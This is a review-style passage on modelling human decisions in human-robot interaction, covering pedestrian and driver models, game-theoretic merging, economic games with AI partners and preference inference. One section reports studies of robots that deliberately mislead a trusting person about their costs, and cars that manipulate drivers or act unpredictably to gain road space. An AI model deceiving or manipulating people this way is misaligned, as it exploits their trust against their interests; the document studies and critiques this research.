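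One solution is to find a constant cause whose effects vary with the situation. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) does this for eyesight. Its simulated pedestrian judges how far away a car is from the car's angle below the horizon. The random error in the angle is the same at every distance, but the resulting error in estimated distance grows as the car gets farther away. For someone with an eye height of 1.6 metres, an angular error of 0.1 degrees changes the estimate by about 1.1 metres for a car 32 metres away and about 4.2 metres for a car 64 metres away. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses into a best estimate of the car's position and speed, and learns by trial and error when to cross.

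Wang and colleagues compared this model with data from 20 people in virtual reality, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person faced 14 approaching cars, some of which slowed down to let them pass. When two cars were the same number of seconds away, people tended to cross more readily in front of the faster one, which was further away. Earlier researchers had described this as a bias in judging arrival times. The model reproduces this tendency without a built-in bias, so it may be a sensible adaptation to imperfect eyesight. The model also reproduces people's responses to cars that give way.

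That conclusion depends on the assumed rewards. Wang and colleagues gave the simulated pedestrian 20 points for crossing safely and subtracted 20 for a collision, with a small penalty for delay. Their full model also includes a dislike of objects that rapidly grow larger in view, which is part of the reward function, not a limit on perception. They fitted the strength of this dislike and the amount of visual error to each person's 14 decisions. With so few decisions per person, it could be hard to distinguish a cautious pedestrian with good eyesight from a bolder one with worse eyesight.

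Another solution is to keep re-estimating the person's limits while they act. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, with 41 people in a full-scale driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h until it approached roadworks. The person, who might have been reading or playing a phone game, then had to take over and change lanes. Each person did this 32 times, and about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision.

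Sun and colleagues' model describes a driver by their error in judging distances, their aversion to rapidly approaching objects, and a delay of up to two seconds between deciding and acting. The program tries 20 combinations of values for these and favours the ones that best explain the last half second of driving. It then simulates the next three seconds to predict whether the car will crash. In one takeover that the paper describes in detail, the estimated delay was high at first, fell as the driver settled in, and rose again shortly before a collision 9.4 seconds after the takeover, so no single value would have described the driver throughout.

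The researchers tested the model on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision:

| Model | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | Warned at least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Limits re-estimated continuously | 89.5% | 58.5% |
| "Rational" driver without these limits | 41.5% | 0% |
| All cars keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 15.0% |

Because all these takeovers ended in a crash, the test couldn't reveal false alarms. A system that warned all the time would have scored 100%. On the road, a model that predicts slow and confused driving might give warnings during many takeovers that would have ended safely.

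Sun and colleagues also checked the estimates against eye-tracking data. When the model inferred unusually poor perception, the driver's gaze was usually also abnormal, with an average match rate above 75%. But gaze counted as abnormal if it was among the most scattered 25% or the most concentrated 10% of patterns in each session, or if fixations were unstable, and any overlap in time counted as a match. With criteria this broad, many matches would have occurred by chance, and the researchers don't report how many.

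The comparison also changed two things at once, because the "rational" driver model had no limits and didn't adapt. A version with the same three parameters held constant would have shown how much of the improvement came from tracking changes in the driver and how much came from modeling drivers' imperfect perception and late reactions.

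## What the person thinks the robot will do

A driver deciding whether to brake for a car that may pull in ahead has to predict what that car will do, unlike a person choosing between two trays of parts. If a robot is driving the other car, it is trying to predict the driver at the same time. The driver's action then depends on what they expect of the robot, as well as on what they want and how carefully they choose. Reddy and colleagues came close to modelling such expectations when they inferred what players believed about a game's physics, but the game's gravity stayed the same whatever the player did, whereas a robot reacts to the person.

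### One merge under different assumptions

Suppose a person is driving on a motorway, and a self-driving car in the next lane signals to move in ahead of them. The person can keep their speed or slow down, and the robot can merge or wait. Their rewards are:

| | Robot merges | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps speed | Person −10, robot −10 | Person 2, robot 0 |
| Person slows down | Person 1, robot 2 | Person 1, robot 0 |

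If the person thinks the robot will merge with probability p, keeping their speed is worth 2 − 12p on average, while slowing down is always worth 1. A person who chooses perfectly therefore keeps their speed only if they think the chance of a merge is below 1 in 12. Two drivers who want the same things and have equally good judgement can act differently if only one of them expects the robot to wait.

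An explicit model has to specify where p comes from. For a robot that is about to merge, the usual assumptions lead to these predictions:

| Assumption about the person | What the person expects | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | A clear lane | Keeps speed |
| Knows the robot's plan and follows | A merge | Slows down |
| Leads | The robot will give way | Keeps speed |
| Reasons one step (level 1) | A merge or a wait, at even odds | Slows down |
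| Reasons two steps (level 2) | A level-1 robot, which waits | Keeps speed |
| Reasons three steps (level 3) | A level-2 robot, which merges | Slows down |

A robot designed on the assumption that people ignore it will plan around them as if they were moving obstacles. Dragan says this makes self-driving cars too cautious, so they get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge. In the example, such a robot would always wait.

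The best-response model instead assumes that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and does whatever is best for themselves given that plan. The robot can use this to choose its own plan:

person's response to plan r: h*(r) = the h that maximises R_person(r, h)

robot's plan: the r that maximises R_robot(r, h*(r))

Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. If the robot leads, it merges, because the person will then slow down, and that outcome is worth 2 to the robot while waiting is worth 0. If the person leads, they keep their speed because the robot's best response is to wait.

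Assigning these roles avoids having to solve the whole game. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. This merge has two equilibria, one where the robot merges and the person slows down, and one where the robot waits and the person keeps their speed, so the theory doesn't predict who will go first. Dragan mentions this problem and the heavy computation involved, and adds that people don't seem to solve such games in everyday tasks.

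Level-k models limit how many steps of reasoning people do. A level-0 person or robot doesn't reason about the other and, in this example, chooses at random. Level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. A level-1 person expects the robot to merge half the time, which makes keeping their speed worth −4, so they slow down. A level-1 robot expects the person to keep their speed half the time, which makes merging worth −4, so it waits. A level-2 person expects the robot to wait, so they keep their speed.

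The prediction reverses with each extra level of reasoning, so a robot that misjudges the person's level by one predicts the wrong action. Other situations are less sensitive to the level. *Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources* (2012) used a level-k model of pilots deciding how far to change heading, and found that going beyond level 1 made little difference to the predicted decisions.

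### Cars that plan for their effect on drivers

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a self-driving car the leader's role. They first used IRL to infer a reward function from people's driving in a simulator. The car then searched for the plan with the best outcome for itself, assuming the human driver would know that plan and respond optimally. It carried out the plan's first step, then searched again. An overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes this as an approximation that makes the game practical to solve. The approach also assumes people can work out the car's plan, which is more plausible for the next second or two than for a whole journey.

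Nobody programmed the car to signal, but some of its plans resembled signals. When it earned extra reward for slowing a driver down, it pulled in front of them. It straddled two lanes to make a driver change lanes, and at a crossroads it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first.

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then met the car in a simulator. They drove more slowly when it was programmed to slow them down than when it had only ordinary driving goals (p < 0.0001). They also moved to the intended side of the road, and more of them went first at the crossroads. Their driving changed in the intended direction but didn't match the model's ideal response. The p-value for speed is probably too small, because the test has 160 degrees of freedom from only ten people.

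The experiment shows that the car could influence people, but it doesn't show that the follower model predicts them better than another model would. Almost any driver brakes when a car pulls in close ahead, even one who reacts by reflex without thinking about the other car's plan.

Influence can also help the person. In the handover task that Dragan describes, the robot held the object so that the person's most comfortable grip for taking it would also be comfortable for putting it down. The person chose a grip without planning ahead, and the robot guided them toward an outcome they both wanted.

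A driver looking at a phone comes closer to fitting the assumption that the person ignores the robot. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) tested a car that edged into a driver's lane and used the driver's reaction to estimate whether they were attentive. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The car's estimates were more accurate when it edged in than when it watched passively. Averaged over both methods, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

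The model represents a distracted driver with a reward function that puts less weight on avoiding collisions. Real drivers playing with a phone presumably want to avoid a crash as much as anyone, but haven't noticed the other car. The two explanations predict similar driving until something changes, such as the other car sounding its horn. A driver who hadn't noticed the car would then brake, while one who cared little about collisions might not.

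### Inferring how people reason about each other

The same ambiguity affects what a robot can infer from an ordinary encounter. If it assumes that a driver who kept their speed knew the robot would merge, it will conclude that the driver doesn't mind a near miss, when the driver may have expected the robot to wait.

IRL methods that fix the leader and follower in advance are vulnerable to this mistake. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) instead infers each driver's reasoning level. In its model, people at each level follow the noisily rational rule, and the value of an action depends on how someone one level lower would respond. For each recorded encounter, the program starts with all levels equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after every action. It then adjusts the reward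 functions to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats the process.

The merge shows why the program has to estimate levels and rewards together. At β = 1, a level-1 person keeps their speed 0.7% of the time and a level-2 person 69% of the time. If the program starts with both levels equally likely, seeing the person keep their speed one time raises the probability of level 2 to 99%. But if a near miss is worth 0 to the person instead of −10, a level-1 person keeps their speed half the time, and the same observation raises the probability of level 2 to only 59%.

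Tian and colleagues tested their method on recordings of people driving in real traffic, with no robot involved. Their method, which infers the levels, explained and reproduced the drivers' behaviour better than one that assigned roles in advance. Tian and colleagues also argue that fixed roles can produce the wrong reward function when a recorded encounter doesn't fit those roles.

The comparison is weaker evidence that drivers reason in levels. A method that can choose a level for each driver has more freedom to fit the data than one with fixed roles. A driver who keeps their speed because they have the right of way would look like a level-2 reasoner, even if they never considered what the other driver was thinking. The method also assumes a driver's level stays constant throughout an encounter.

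In a study of physical cooperation, pairs of people moved a virtual couch together, each controlling one end through a device that let them feel forces. The researchers' model assumed that each person expected a perfectly rational partner but chose their own forces by the noisily rational rule. It matched the couch's movements more closely than a model in which both people were perfectly rational. In the perfectly rational model, clumsy pushes counted as evidence that people cared less about reaching the goal.

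Some of the improvement could come simply from having an adjustable β. The couch also ended up closer to the goal when the person who pushed first put in more effort relative to their partner (p = 0.003). The researchers suggest that a robot should therefore be more active when it leads. But this is only a correlation, and pairs who understood each other well might have found it easier both to let one person lead and to reach the goal. No robot took part, so the result doesn't show how people respond when a robot pushes first.

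### Robots that exploit people's trust

People also use a robot's actions to infer what it is trying to do. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies what happens when the robot knows this. In its example, a person and a robot set a table. Each can bring up to two plates on each of two trips, but they can't carry plates on the same trip. Both gain 1 for every plate that reaches the table. The penalty for carrying n plates is θn², where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

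The person doesn't know the robot's θ, but has good reason to think it is low. The robot's best plan depends on which of four models it uses for the person:

| Robot's model of the person | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: already knows the robot's θ | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic: will believe any θ the robot chooses | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
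| Bayesian: knows the robot may try to mislead them | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting: assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

An honest robot compares 2 − 4θ for bringing two plates with 1 − θ for bringing one, so it brings two whenever θ is below 1/3. When a trusting person sees the robot bring one plate, they conclude that θ is at least 1/3 and carry the rest themselves. A Bayesian person realises that a robot with a lower θ might bring one plate to mislead them, so they remain unconvinced and the robot gains nothing from the trick. Fooling the trusting person leaves the robot 0.4 better off and the person 2 worse off, and three plates reach the table instead of four.

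Suspicion doesn't always protect people. Even a Bayesian person who initially thinks every θ from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely needs to see only one plate to be convinced that carrying is hard for the robot.

In a simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. A robot using the trusting model began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to take over. The table ended up closer to the goal, which lowered the total cost for both. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the trusting model could lead to higher costs than the Nash or optimistic model.

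Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to play a computer game in which they used a keyboard to balance a pole on a cart while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. One version of the robot always helped to balance the pole. The other began by unbalancing it to encourage the person to get involved. Each person played five rounds with each version.

| | Robot that helped | Robot that first unbalanced the pole |
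|---|---|---|
| "I could tell what the robot wanted" (out of 7) | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| "The robot wanted to keep the pole upright" | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| "I adapted to the robot" | 3.75 | 5.10 |

Each score combines two related questions, only one of which is quoted here. People controlled the cart for more of the time with the unbalancing robot (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05). People felt they understood both robots about equally well, yet they tended to think, wrongly, that keeping the pole upright was not the unbalancing robot's goal.

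The survey suggests that the robot misled people, but it doesn't show that this made them work harder, since an unbalanced pole needs more correction whatever they believe about the robot. The study used fixed rules inspired by the Nash and trusting models and didn't test the optimistic or Bayesian model with people, so it can't show which of the four predicts people best. It also can't show whether anyone would still be fooled after many more rounds.

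### What people learn from repeated encounters

A model of what people expect can become wrong because people learn. Suppose the merging robot always waits if the driver keeps their speed. A driver who has never seen it before thinks it is equally likely to merge or wait, so they slow down, as the follower model predicts. They then watch it give way to other cars. If they started as though they had already seen it merge once and wait once, they put the chance of a merge at 1/(n + 2) after seeing it wait n times. After eleven waits this is below 1 in 12, so the driver keeps their speed. The follower model now predicts the wrong action, even though the driver wants the same things and chooses as carefully as before.

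How soon this happens depends on how much the driver remembers. A driver who remembers only the last three sightings never puts the chance of a merge below 1 in 5, so they keep slowing down. In 2016, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a bounded-memory model of how people and robots adapt to each other. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* notes that their robot fully accounts for its uncertainty about the person when planning, but only for tasks with discrete states and actions. Their approach suits a task with a few distinct strategies better than continuous steering.

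*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a leader-follower car keeps its influence. People met the car 12 times each on a simulated motorway, at a crossroads and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress, while the car earned reward for slowing them down. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or pass.

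The car's influence faded in both groups. The online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first (p < 0.001). This change was significant on the motorway and at the crossroads, but not at the roundabout (p = 0.25), where people had rarely yielded to begin with. In all three settings, the people with steering wheels got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first.

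Participants with steering wheels had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just learning to steer. But they may have been getting better at driving around other cars in general, rather than learning about this one. Changing the car's strategy halfway through would have helped separate these explanations. People also had good reason to resist a car that was trying to slow them down, so influence might last longer when it benefits the person, as in the handover task.

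Sagheb and colleagues proposed making robots harder to predict. In simulations, an unpredictable car slowed drivers more than a standard car, including drivers who expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters. They then tested 11 people who had to cross the path of a real drone while fetching blocks. One drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The other varied this distance, so people couldn't be sure when it would back off. Each person crossed paths with each drone 25 times.

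The unpredictable drone spent less time backing away (p < 0.001). However, the test has 327 degrees of freedom, and 11 people making 25 crossings each provide only 275 pairs. The drones also gave way at different distances, which could have affected how long they reversed even if people had expected the same from both. The predictable drone backed away more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, as it would if people were learning when it gives way, but the change wasn't significant. The reported p-value of 0.09 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18.

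The robot can model how people change instead of only adding unpredictability. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a person's action depends on the situation and on a hidden strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The robot's behaviour can change both this strategy and how the person will react in future, so someone who slowed down after the first few merges might speed up after later ones. The robot keeps a probability for each possibility, updates it as the person acts, and considers the effect on later encounters when choosing its action.

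Twenty people drove in a simulator with three versions of the car, meeting each one 30 times on a motorway and 30 times at a crossroads. One version used the leader-follower model, another added random noise to that model's actions, and the third used the changing model of the person. All three influenced people at first. According to Sagheb and colleagues, people then learned to avoid or work around the first two, but the third kept slowing them down on the motorway and crossing ahead of them at the crossroads.

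On average, people made less progress with the car that used the changing model than with either of the other cars (p < 0.001 for each comparison, in both settings). It also had the fewest collisions at the crossroads, but about as many as the noisy car on the motorway. The reported tests compare averages over all the encounters, so they don't directly test whether the influence declined more slowly. They also appear to assume that each person's 30 encounters are independent. Because each encounter began as soon as the previous one ended, the study provides little evidence about people who meet a robot once a day for a month.

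These experiments measured how well the car influenced people, not how accurately it predicted them. Participants rated the car with the changing model as the hardest to predict and said it made them change their driving the most. Unpredictability may help a car competing for space, but the person at the lamp table needs to know where the robot's arm will go next.

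## Whether people treat a robot as they treat a person

An explicit model can include a term for how much a person cares about a partner's success. If researchers fit that term to data on people interacting with other people, the fitted value may not hold when the partner is a robot or a program.

Suppose the person at the lamp table can stop work to pass a colleague a tool. Stopping has a value of −1 to them, and helping has a value of 1. They also think there is an even chance that the colleague will later return the favour, which would be worth 2. Helping is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 + 1 − 1 = 1 more than carrying on, and at β = 1 they help 73% of the time. When a robot replaces the colleague, they help only 50% of the time. They may not care about helping a machine, or they may care as much as before but expect no favours from it. Either change alone would make helping worth the same as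 carrying on.

The two explanations require different changes to the model. If the person's preferences have changed, the designer has to refit the reward function for robot partners. If their beliefs have changed, the designer can keep the reward function but has to re-estimate what the person expects, and the model has to update that estimate as the person watches the robot. Once the robot has proved as helpful as the colleague, a person whose beliefs had changed goes back to helping 73% of the time, while a person whose preferences had changed stays at 50%.

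### What each game can show

Researchers study such choices with economic games, in which they set the payoffs. A purely self-interested player would behave as follows:

| Game | The choice | Prediction from self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | How much money to give a recipient who has no say | Nothing |
| Ultimatum | Accept a proposed split, or reject it so that nobody gets anything | Accept anything above zero |
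| Trust (second player) | Repay a partner's cooperation, or take more and leave them nothing | Take more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect, without knowing the partner's choice | Defect, whatever the partner may do |
| Chicken | The same, but joint defection is the worst result | Do the opposite of what the partner will probably do |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate for a large shared prize, or take a smaller safe one | Cooperate if the partner probably will |
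| Guessing game | Pick the number closest to two thirds of the average | Depends on the others; zero if everyone reasons perfectly |

People often share and cooperate with human partners even when models of self-interest predict they won't, so the test is whether they do so as often with a machine.

In the dictator game, the dictator doesn't have to predict what the recipient will do, and the second player in the trust game already knows what the partner did. If people are more selfish towards machines in these roles, the reason can't be that they expect the machine to treat them badly. In the guessing game, by contrast, choices depend almost entirely on what players expect others to do. Both preferences and expectations can matter in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers have to ask players what they expect their partner to do.

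### Exploiting a cooperative program

The clearest evidence of changed preferences comes from games with software. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI system being developed to reason like a person. The AI system reproduced the choices people made in each game. The trust game had 403 participants, and the other games had just over 200 each.

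| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI system as from a person, but they cooperated with it less when they could gain by defecting. The largest difference was among second players in the trust game, who knew that their partner had already cooperated. These players chose between 70 points for each partner and 100 for themselves with none for the other.

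If a second player values each of the partner's points as much as w of their own, cooperating is worth 70 + 70w and defecting is worth 100. With β at 0.05 per point, the 75% who cooperated with people imply w = 0.75, while the 34% who cooperated with the AI system imply w = 0.24. Lowering β while holding w at 0.75 could not explain the 34%, because noise alone can't make people choose the higher-valued option less than half the time.

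The evidence from the other games is weaker. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken were significant on one-sided tests (p = 0.028 and 0.025), but both p-values would be about 0.05 on two-sided tests.

The prisoner's dilemma also suggests that a fixed weight on the partner's points is the wrong kind of term. In this version, cooperating cost a player 30 points and gave the partner an extra 70, whatever the partner did, so expectations shouldn't have mattered to someone with a fixed w. Yet among players who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI system. Among the rest, the study's counts give 17% and 16%. People seem to care about repaying cooperation, and to care less when a machine offers it. (Those who planned to defect may also have been more inclined to expect defection.)

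Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to test whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. A player who defected against a cooperative partner would have won by 50 points to 0, but if both had cooperated, each would have earned 100. People did not cooperate significantly less with the AI system than with a human, so personal gain seems to matter more than rivalry.

The change in preferences does not appear everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier participants in the United States. People in Japan cooperated with the AI system as much as with humans. They also felt similarly about exploiting either partner, whereas Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The researchers had predicted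 some exploitation in Japan too. A weight fitted in one country may therefore be wrong for another, although the two samples came from different online labour markets and may have differed in other ways.

People may exploit a program because they think nobody loses by it. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested this in a laboratory with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. In a single prisoner's dilemma, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person, but in repeated games they cooperated with it less. Players who said they expected cooperation were more likely to defect if their partner was artificial. This again suggests that people's preferences change when they play against a machine, even one that plays for a human. The result for single games conflicts with the small difference that Karpus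 and colleagues found in the United States.

People may cooperate more with a fair program than with one that always cooperates. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents occasionally broke promises made before the game. This result doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from people's preferences and how much from their beliefs. A fair agent gives people reason to expect retaliation if they defect, and may also make defecting feel more like breaking a rule.

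*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players that found people act more selfishly towards them. A model based on self-interest might therefore work better with machines than with people. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end. Game theory gives a threshold for cooperation in such games, and this threshold predicted people's choices better when they faced a profit-maximising algorithm. This result doesn't identify the cause either, because people might care less about such a partner or find it easier to anticipate.

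### Expecting a machine to reason further

Beliefs are the more likely explanation in the guessing game. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students picked numbers from 0 to 100 in groups of three, with a £3 prize for the number closest to two thirds of the group's average. Their average choice fell from 29 when they played against other students to 23 when they then played against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude (p = 0.004).

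If the other two players' choices average m, a player hits the target exactly by choosing 4m/7. A choice of 29 therefore makes sense for a player who expects the others to average about 51, and a choice of 23 for one who expects about 40. The students apparently expected the programs to choose lower numbers, which in this game implies more steps of reasoning, like those in the level-k models of merging drivers.

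Much of the shift came from students who chose zero. Three did so against people and 11 against the language models. Ten of those 11 explained their choice by what they believed about the models. Six thought the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone shared the prize.

Students with strong strategic reasoning were more likely than other students to choose zero against the models (36% versus 10%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Barak and Costa-Gomes identified these students partly by whether they had found the best strategy in a simpler two-player version of the game. The paper lists 12 students in this group in one place and 17 in another.

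The order of play is a larger problem. Everyone played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game longer. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before the relevant game against people. In those sessions, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.15).

The students' belief was also wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, so any student who picked a number below 50 would have beaten them. The students got no feedback until the end, so the experiment doesn't show how soon they would have corrected the mistake. A robot's model of such a person should keep the person's reward function the same and update what the person expects from their partner.

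### Giving money to pictured robots

Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, ran four studies with a total of 451 students in India and the Netherlands. The students saw pictures of 18 commercial robots, including the robot dog Aibo, the surgical robot da Vinci and the humanoid Sophia, and decided how much of 250 rupees or 10 euros to give each one.

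| Version of the game | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 48% |
| Real money | 35% |
| Real money, after first deciding whether to give anything | 18% |

In the real-money versions, students received what they kept in one randomly chosen round. Those who first had to decide whether to give anything said yes in 39% of rounds, and in those rounds they gave about 46% of the money. The extra question reduced the number of gifts more than their size. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler game may have made people feel the experimenters expected them to share.

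A robot's likeability was the best predictor of how much it received. In an analysis of three of the studies, likeability had a standardised coefficient of 0.34, compared with 0.13 each for human-likeness and suitability for tasks such as cooking or caring for family. Students tended to give something to every robot or nothing to any of them. The two countries did not differ significantly once the analysis accounted for how students rated the robots.

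These studies can't show whether people treat robots as they treat other people, because none of the recipients were human. Dev and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which people gave other humans 28% and 30% on average. The robots received more than these averages in one real-money version and less in the other.

The offers contradict pure self-interest, but they don't show what people care about. A robot has no use for money, so people may have been following a norm of sharing. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula that allows for this:

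u = x − γ(c − c*)² if c is below c*

u = x otherwise

Here x is the money a person keeps, c is what they give, c* is the amount the norm requires, and γ is how much they mind breaking the norm. With 10 euros to divide, the best gift is c* − 1/(2γ), if that is positive. Someone who thinks the norm is 5 euros and has γ = 1/3 gives 3.50 euros, and so does someone who thinks the norm is 4 euros and has γ = 1, so researchers can't distinguish these two people from their dictator offers alone.

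Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms separately, in two experiments with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate each decision was, and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. They rated dictators' offers as less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf than when a person had, although the most common response did not change. They also considered it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's in the ultimatum game. A model of how people respond to machine offers may therefore need a different norm term in its reward function. These ratings concern software that acts for a person, and they don't show what participants would do with their own money.

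### A physical robot that comments on the game

In *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2021), about 500 students in Milan played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or with NAO, the small humanoid robot from the balloon game. In each round, players could keep 3 euros or transfer them to their partner, who received double. Students played the first round online without knowing who or what their partner was, then met the partner in the laboratory. If either player had failed to cooperate, half of the partners responded with an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment.

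Students were less likely to cooperate with the robot than with a person. A comment made them more likely to cooperate in the next round, and the effect did not depend on whether the robot or the person made it. Comments didn't change anyone's payoffs, so a model based only on money would not predict this effect.

The cooperation rates can't show whether students' preferences or beliefs changed. A transfer cost the student 3 euros and gave the partner 6. Students might have kept the money because they cared less about the robot's earnings or because they doubted that it would cooperate in later rounds. The effect of the comments is just as ambiguous, since an apology suggests that the partner will cooperate next time, while a reprimand reminds the student of a norm. Researchers could find out which part of the model to revise by asking students to predict the robot's next choice before and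 after each comment.

### When a better offer is less attractive

A simple reward model predicts that adding money to an offer makes people more likely to accept it. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) tested this at a university in New Zealand. A man or a NAO robot called out to passers-by and offered them a leftover cookie. In half of the conditions, the offer included $2 for eating it. The passers-by didn't know they were in a study, and an experimenter secretly controlled the robot. Online participants in the United States saw a picture of the man or the robot and said what they would do.

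The study's fitted model implies these acceptance rates:

| Who made the offer | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |
| Man, in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, in a picture | 53% | 40% |

Adding money made every offer less attractive. Lebrun and colleagues attribute this to "phantom costs", the hidden dangers or motives that people imagine when someone is too generous without a good reason. Among people who met the robot in person, 12% mentioned such suspicions when it offered only a cookie and 47% when it added $2. The figures for the man were 7% and 41%.

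The money therefore seems to have changed what people believed about the offer. They presumably still wanted $2, but wondered what was wrong with the cookie. If β is 1 per dollar, the suspicion aroused by the money offset about $3.30 of value when the robot made the offer and about $3.80 when the man did. A robot whose model left out suspicion would have to infer that people dislike receiving money, and would then wrongly expect them to refuse a refund. The model should instead include a term for suspected drawbacks, which shrinks when the offer comes with a convincing explanation. Earlier experiments without robots support adding this term, since people were more willing to buy a suspiciously cheap flight once they learned that the seats were uncomfortable.

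In person, the rates at which people accepted a cookie from the robot and from the man did not differ significantly. When shown pictures, people were much more willing to accept one from the robot than from the man, partly because many refused on principle to take food from a human stranger. An online survey alone would have misrepresented how people respond to a physical robot.

In the in-person comparison, another 388 people noticed the robot but walked on, compared with 17 for the man. Those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting, so comparing the robot's two offers with each other is more reliable than comparing them with the man's.

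*The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), a later online study, examined whether suspicion depends on how human a robot seems. The analysis covered 664 people who imagined that one of five pictured robots, or a man, had offered them a parking space, with or without $10 for using it. The money led people to attribute more of a mind to whoever made the offer, which made them more suspicious. People were more suspicious of robots that seemed alive or disturbing, and less suspicious of those that seemed sociable or to act with intention. Making a robot more humanlike could therefore increase or reduce suspicion.

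Some people suspect a human behind the robot. The 2026 paper describes an earlier study in which a human or robot sales agent offered a discount of about 5% or 85% on a car. When the researchers described the agent as autonomous, people became more suspicious of the agent and its manager, but not of the car. A model of such a customer needs to include the customer's beliefs about the business that uses the robot, because the robot's honest behaviour may do little to change them.

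## Inferring preferences with a wrong model of the person

If a robot has the wrong planner (its model of how people turn preferences into actions), it may conclude from refused offers that people dislike receiving money, and each further refusal will make it more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the reward function, so a robot can't avoid this error by inferring the two together from behaviour.

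### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose the person at the lamp table always reaches for the left tray, which holds the sockets. Each of these explanations pairs a reward function with a planner, and each predicts the same reach:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Sockets | Always takes the best option |
| To avoid sockets | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Reaches left whatever the rewards |
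| To make exactly the movements they make | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce that behaviour for every reward function.

The most troublesome explanation is that the person wants to avoid sockets and always chooses badly. In the noisily rational formula, this means changing the signs of both β and R, which leaves every choice probability the same in any room. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares this to two theories that make identical predictions. No data can separate them, and either works for prediction. A robot that only has to keep its arm out of the person's way could therefore use either explanation, but a robot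 that fetches parts could not, because it should bring sockets under one explanation and take them away under the other.

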